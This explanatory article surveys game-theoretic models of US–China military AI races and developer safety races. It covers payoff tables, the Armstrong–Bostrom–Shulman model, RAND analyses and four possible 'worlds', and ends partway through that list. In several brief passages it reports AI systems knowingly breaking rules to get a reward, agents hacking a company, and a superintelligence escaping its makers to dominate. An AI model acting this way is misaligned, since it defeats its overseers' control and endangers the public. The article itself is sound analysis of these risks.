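# Military AI races and rival superintelligences: what game-theoretic models say about their outcomes

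## What is a military AI race, and how does game theory describe one?

A military AI race is a competition between states to build or field artificial intelligence (AI) that would give them an advantage in war. In practice, people who use the phrase mean the United States and China. Much of the worry concerns two kinds of AI that do not yet exist, or whose existence experts dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect this within a decade.

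Suppose two states each think the other may build an AI that decides who wins future wars. Each can hurry, which means less testing and weaker safeguards, or hold back and hope the other does too. The better choice may depend on what the other state does, which neither can be sure of. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Scholars have applied it to arms races since the Cold War, mostly to explain how states get stuck in situations that they all dislike but none can escape on its own.

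### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the choices open to them, their payoffs, and the information they have. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model of the AI race for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The players are two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes effort away from managing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives a payoff B once the technology spreads to it. Both payoffs are positive. Each country chooses its pace without seeing the other's choice, and both hold the same view of the benefits and dangers.

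A payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, taking everything into account, including money, fear, prestige and the chance of disaster. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer firms, so they leave firms out of this model.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. You can find one in a small table by checking each cell to see whether either player would do better by switching while the other stays put. If neither would, the cell is an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one.

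### Three small games

In the tables below, Blue chooses the row and Red chooses the column. Each cell gives Blue's payoff first and Red's second, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a military AI race, defecting means racing.

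| Prisoner's dilemma | Red holds back | Red races |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blue races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red holds back, Blue gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Red races, Blue gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Blue therefore does better by racing whatever Red does, and the same is true for Red. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust doesn't solve this, because Blue would race even if it knew for certain that Red would hold back. Preventing the race requires changing the payoffs. For instance, a penalty of 2 points on any state that races would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state does.

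In a trust game, or stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and otherwise wants to defect. The payoffs are the same as in the last table, except that shared restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3.

| Trust game | Red holds back | Red races |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Blue races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the probability Blue assigns to Red holding back. Blue's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so Blue does better by holding back when p is above one half. Two states that would both prefer to stop can therefore keep racing indefinitely only because each expects the other to race.

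Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each side wants the other to yield, and the worst result for both is that neither does.

| Chicken | Red holds back | Red races |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Blue races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which one state races and the other gives way, and the states disagree about which they want. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it can no longer stop, which is a fine tactic until both use it. A further equilibrium has each side choosing at random. With these numbers each races half the time, and the crash comes in one case out of four. Lower the payoff of the crash from 1 to −10 and each side races only one time in thirteen, so that both race about once in 169 cases. (The trust game has a random equilibrium as well, at the same one-half threshold worked out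 above.)

The three games differ in whether a state would rather win alone than share in restraint, and whether it would rather race than trail a rival that is already racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather win alone, and would rather race than trail. In the trust game, it prefers shared restraint to winning alone, but would still rather race than trail. In chicken, it would rather win alone, but would rather trail than have both sides race. Much of the disagreement over AI races is about these two preferences, even when nobody writes out a payoff table.

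### What shifts the payoffs and the beliefs

A security dilemma exists when a state's steps to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues, following a 1978 article by political scientist Robert Jervis, hold that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits that description fairly well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025, with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues) that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. A data centre that Blue builds for its economy looks to Red like one built for war, and in a trust game that can be enough to push p below the threshold.

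Contributors to the same collection disagree about whether speed makes this better or worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when each state must guess at its rival's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage expects speed itself to cause the harm, because rivals in a hurry cut corners. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy. If they are right, speeding up the race would reduce that openness.

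How confident a state must be in its rival's restraint also depends on what it stands to lose. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. Suppose that a state which holds back alone in the trust game gives its rival such an advantage, and so gets −5 instead of 1. The payoffs for racing are unchanged, but Blue must now be more than seven-eighths sure that Red will hold back, instead of more than half sure, for holding back to make sense.

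Nobody knows whether AI could give a state such a lead over a nuclear power. Some analysts fear that it could track down submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps collection, doubts it. He argues that no state could test a disarming strike in real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. His objection looks strong for systems that engineers can describe today, but it is weaker for a superintelligence, whose methods are by definition hard to foresee. Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so fear of a first strike can drive a government to act even if the strike is impossible.

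Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues count this as the one danger that earlier arms races did not have, and they point to systems that already break rules knowingly in pursuit of a reward, among them the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. Its effect on the tables depends on where it strikes:

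- If it makes a race between two hurried states worse than trailing behind, and leaves the lone winner's prize alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken.
- If it spoils the winner's prize, so that shared restraint is worth more, while trailing still looks worse than racing, the result is a trust game.
- If it does both, each state does best by holding back whatever the other does, and no race takes place between governments that see this.

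A race might end in a unipolar outcome, where one superintelligence or its owner dominates, or a multipolar outcome, where several superintelligences coexist and none is dominant. States now exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy. A superintelligence that had escaped its makers might put itself at the top.

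### Three competitions under one name

The editors of the Kreps collection acknowledge that its contributors don't share a single definition of a race, and they mention an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone. Understanding the models in the following sections requires distinguishing three competitions.

Armed forces compete to add AI to their existing weapons and command staffs. According to Rendall and colleagues, scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about this kind of AI, which works only in specific domains. The contest has no endpoint. Each system an army fields gives it a small gain, and rivals can often copy the idea. The danger comes from speed, because automated forces leave people less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine.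 The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

The competition to build AGI first has a finish line, or its participants think it does. Abraham and colleagues build one into their definition of AGI as a sharp break from existing AI that brings payoffs of a different order. If AGI instead arrived gradually, with each step spreading to rivals within months, there would be less to gain from being first and less reason to hurry.

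If two or more superintelligences come to exist, they would deal with each other, and the players might then be the AI systems themselves, with goals that no government chose. There is no track record of such dealings, so predictions about them rest on models and analogies.

People often use evidence about one of these competitions to argue about another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to race for other kinds of progress. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, rebuts several arguments that use evidence this way. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't show that it will win, because industry uses almost two-thirds of that power and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack.

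### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The United States leads China in the race to AGI by a little more than half a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by November the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one scored 47. It adds that tighter limits on chips and on copying from American models might increase the lag to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing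 power.

Other measures suggest a much closer race. In July Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) declared that the American lead had almost disappeared, after a Chinese model came out ahead in tests of front-end coding. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models on that benchmark were Chinese. A small difference in scores, especially on one test, does not necessarily mean a short lag in time. The estimates in months deserve more weight because they use broader sets of tests, but they compare released models and give little information about what either country's laboratories have not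 released.

The American and Chinese governments talk about AI development very differently. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", while conceding that the technology needs careful handling, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Xi Jinping had said in July that AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country". In Shenzhen he called for coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Such statements are weak evidence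 of either government's intentions, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in praising cooperation. American policy has also been mixed. Washington allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, then restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, a few weeks after CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* had reported on a new line of contact.

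People disagree about whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues find no public sign that it is, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race, as saying that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in an industry that profits from it. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the alarm over DeepSeek's January 2025 model with the alarm over Sputnik in 1957. People on the other side point to the size of the US lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked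 people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

The sceptics have the better evidence about China's declared aims, but it is not conclusive, because Chinese laboratories build nearly the same kind of systems whatever Beijing calls the work, and speeches would not mention a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. In a trust game, Beijing would race if it thought American restraint too unlikely, even if it had no wish to reach superintelligence first.

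## Why would competing developers accept more danger than any of them wants?

Developers usually choose how much safety work to do, such as how many weeks of testing to add or how many safeguards to build, rather than simply whether to race. Each addition takes time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The standard model of this trade-off comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which *AI & Society* published in 2016.

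### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

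A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5 and not much if they run from 0 to 10.

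Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

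In equilibrium, es/μ = 1/n, so the teams choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

When e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose complete safety (s = 1) and face no risk, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60 per cent risk. All five would prefer that everyone chose complete safety. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff would then be 0.2, compared with 0.08 at the equilibrium. But complete safety doesn't last, because if one team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other four stay at 1, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 25 per cent and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.225. The others then have the same reason to cut.

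Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where every team knows them all. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the risks of disaster are:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

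With private information, a team of capability x in a race of n teams chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1 this is x/n, so in a two-team race a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. Weak teams cut safety the most because they seldom win, and so seldom suffer from their own carelessness. Stronger teams then reduce their safety to stay ahead. The most capable team still wins every time, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

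With public information, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead, while one with a gap of 1 or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

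The two kinds of information differ most when skill matters a lot (when μ is large). With private information, there is danger only if all n teams happen to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, there is danger whenever a team is close behind the leader, which becomes rarer only in proportion to 1/μ. At e = 1 and μ = 10, two teams face a risk of 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information. For five teams, the risks are 0.5 and 22 per cent.

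This ranking can flip when both enmity and μ are low. With both at 0.5, two teams face a 78 per cent risk of disaster with private information and a 67 per cent risk with public information. Total ignorance is never riskier than either.

This result is limited because, in the model, a team that learns about capabilities learns nothing about how dangerous the technology is. A real laboratory that discovers it is close to a powerful system may also discover reasons to fear it, and take more care. Knowing how far a rival has got is also different from knowing how it got there. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that publish all their findings immediately. None can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings, and this is a serious gap for a race between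 states.

### When more teams help

Adding teams never lowers the risk when teams know no one's capabilities or everyone's. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. This exception applies to races that are already fairly safe. At e = 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.3, at which point the risk with two teams is only 2.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who split up a team to exploit the exception would need a way to make the halves forget each other's capabilities.

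In most newer models, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide a fixed pool of resources among firms and find that dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These percentages mean little in themselves, since Gan takes the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and fits the model to it. The upward trend is more informative, and it holds when each extra laboratory adds its own hazard, though Gan shows this only numerically and for up to five laboratories.

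### How much depends on enmity

The figures in the table assume the highest enmity the model allows. If enmity is halved to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

Most people would say that human extinction is much worse than losing to a rival. A government that thinks disaster ten times as bad as a rival's success has an enmity of 0.1. With public information and μ = 2, two such governments face a risk of about 5 per cent instead of 42. That is still an alarming number, but it shows how much of the danger comes from setting defeat equal to disaster. (A larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race in every model: in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large it is.)

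Enmity might also be higher than 1 if a government would rather see a disaster than its rival win. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of their analysis. Putting e = 2 into their no-information formula raises the risk for two teams from zero to 50 per cent. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, which suggests an enmity close to or above 1.

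Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two sources of enmity, existing hostility and the size of the prize. As an example of the first, they presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The size of the prize matters because even bitter enemies have little reason to take extra risks to develop a new fighter jet first, since coming second would do them little harm.

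Sharing the prize may reduce the danger by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the firms pledge half, and regard the gift as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and the risk of disaster in a two-team race with public information falls from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues worry that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. The problem is worse between states, since no court could make the winner pay and a military advantage is harder to share than money.

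### Luck, secrecy and races between states

In the original Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 73 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

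Luck mostly makes the race safer, because it reduces the advantage of cutting corners. It also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Below that it is safer, because states that can see they are far apart in the race compete less, and states that can see they are level have less to gain from a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

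Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more transparent race might be more stable therefore holds under some conditions but fails when two states are nearly level and a small edge decides the outcome. However, nobody can measure m or say whether a seven-month lead is a large or small Δ.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare two American responses to the Soviet Union. In the 1950s Moscow exaggerated its arsenal of long-range missiles without proving the claim, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly proved that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and it also started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the first race by hidden capabilities and the second by visible ones. But the United States sped up both times, against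 the same rival and in the same years, so fear of the Soviet Union explains both races about as well. The United States also went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead.

The atomic bomb better illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the work was secret and heavily funded. The Manhattan Project later went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller, one of its physicists, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Even in this case, competition explains only some of the risk-taking, since the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

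Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a state that eventually loses may run dangerous tests along the way. If both states' precautions count equally, then in the earlier case of two teams that know nothing, with e = 1, μ = 2 and no luck, safety falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk rises from zero to 50 per cent. Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. This version seems more realistic for AI, because an escaped system would be dangerous whether or not its makers were ahead.

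A wide lead does not always reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deploying risky technologies, and in it a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival waits until it has caught up before using one. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap lowers the risk in that model when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Races in which developers copy one another

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose their speed at every date and can pause. Other models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium.

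*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who meet in pairs and race over many rounds. Safe developers give up a small amount of payoff in every round. Unsafe ones keep it and move v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but they finish v times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off when all developers are safe if 1 > (1 − p)v, or p > 1 − 1/v. Safety needs a higher p to spread, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each type, a safe developer collects half a prize in total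 and an unsafe one collects (1 − p)v times one and a half prizes. Safety therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
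- Above 78 per cent, the danger is great enough that safe development spreads without any regulation.

The middle band grows when each race has more than two developers, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. In very long races, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe development usually prevails. Han and colleagues also find cases where regulators should encourage more risk.

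The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, so that last result does not by itself make a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe acceptable. In the model's basic form, a setback hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds for short races when the developers share the damage, but a disaster that also killed bystanders would make unsafe development worse for society than these payoffs imply.

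*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier model by placing the developers on networks. Unsafe development becomes much less common if a few developers have far more connections than the rest, but barely changes if connections are evenly spread. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns more in every round by cutting corners, whatever its opponent does. The only drawback is that each unsafe move adds to the risk that the company later loses everything it has earned in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind cut corners more often.

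Copying makes more sense for companies that release a product every few months than for two governments racing once for superintelligence, who have no earlier winners to imitate. Most of these models also assume that the winner takes everything or nearly so, but the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that AI development need not work that way. If the winner's advantage is smaller, developers may even go too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes hold back a product so that a rival can make the mistakes first.

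## Is the race between two states a prisoner's dilemma?

Two states that trust each other can stop racing if the race is a trust game, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues has the prisoner's dilemma in its title, but its model can produce either game, depending on the parameter values.

### When a shared danger changes the game

Two countries that choose the same pace each have an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x, which is below one half. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B, as before. If either country accelerates, both also suffer harm c when AGI arrives, whichever country builds it. This harm represents misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

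Suppose A = 100, B = 50 and x = 0.3. If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Being first is worth 50 more than being second, so accelerating gains it 10. The general formula for this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. If it is smaller, the result is a trust game, which they call a coordination game. With these numbers, a country's payoffs are:

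| What the country does | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as its rival does | 75 | 75 |
| Accelerates alone | 80 | 65 |
| Accelerates, as its rival does | 70 | 55 |
| Holds back alone | 60 | 45 |

When c is 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When c is 20, a country should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. The confidence it needs is the gain divided by c, so it falls to 10 per cent when c is 100. But however large c is, a country does better to accelerate if its rival is certain to, because both will incur c anyway and the country can only change its chance of coming first.

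This last result depends on the assumption that one hurried country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that the danger causes a loss of 5 when one country hurries and 20 when both do. Accelerating alone still yields 80, but a country whose rival is accelerating now gets 60 by holding back and 55 by joining in, so the game becomes chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that view by assuming the loss is the same in both cases.

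### What repeated play changes

Governments can change their pace from year to year. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they defect in every one, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep them cooperating. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game.

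Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, both countries receive a payoff from ordinary AI progress. In one strategy they study, called grim trigger, each country holds back until either one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

If every path earns the same interim return, a country that breaks the truce keeps its advantage for only one round. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the gain of 10 from the earlier example becomes an expected gain of only 1, so restraint can last if c is above 1 instead of above 10. The effect weakens as AGI gets closer. With an 80 per cent chance per round, c must be above 8.

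Interim returns can cancel this benefit. If accelerating earns a country just one extra point per round, then at a 10 per cent chance of AGI the cost must again exceed 10. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easiest when holding back brings higher interim returns than racing. This condition is hard to meet because faster development usually brings better products sooner, although it also costs more. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

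In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. The two RAND papers' findings on repetition may differ because a grim trigger deters only if there is a later round in which to punish, and a weapon that settles the contest would remove that round.

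### Do the reasons for racing also make it too dangerous?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, A and c are separate numbers, so the prize can be enormous while the danger stays small. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the two rise together. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

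One consequence is a higher risk of war. If an American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
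- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres it would need.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Loss of control also becomes more likely. To overpower every other army and AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. This third danger may not deter a government much, because the officials who decide whether to race could gain the power themselves.

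Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustrative table, holding back together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. They infer that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

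The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, and including them would lower the figure. If racing ended in one of the three disasters half the time, the United States would need to be 50 per cent sure. For 11 per cent to be enough, racing would have to end in disaster about eight times out of nine. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They make a good case that the danger grows with the prize, but they don't show that it grows enough.

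How much danger it takes to make the race a trust game depends on what a state stands to win. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assigns a value of 0 to shared restraint, W to victory, and −D for everyone to a superintelligence that escapes control. The race becomes a trust game when the probability of losing control is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that victory might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner could shape the entire future.

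The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. The post stresses this because fear of defeat is the usual argument for racing. But the severity of defeat still affects how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is only as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If defeat is as bad as doom, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. So a state that dreads defeat may race even in a trust game.

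### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, build a fuller model in which a state may hold back even against a racing rival. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses halts for long enough to make its system completely safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. The rest of the model depends on four quantities:

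- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a disaster would be for both states. A disaster is worth −C.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness m, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10.

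Suppose that neither state is ahead, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing when C is above about 1.6.

A state has much less reason to pause if its rival is racing. Pausing would cut its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but reduce the risk of disaster only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the racing rival would probably win. It should pause only if C is above about 8.9.

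Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", which differ in what the two states end up doing:

- In *Preemption*, both race. For two level states with these numbers, this happens when C is below 1.6.
- In *Trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to. This happens when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause without needing any assurance. This happens when C is above 8.9.
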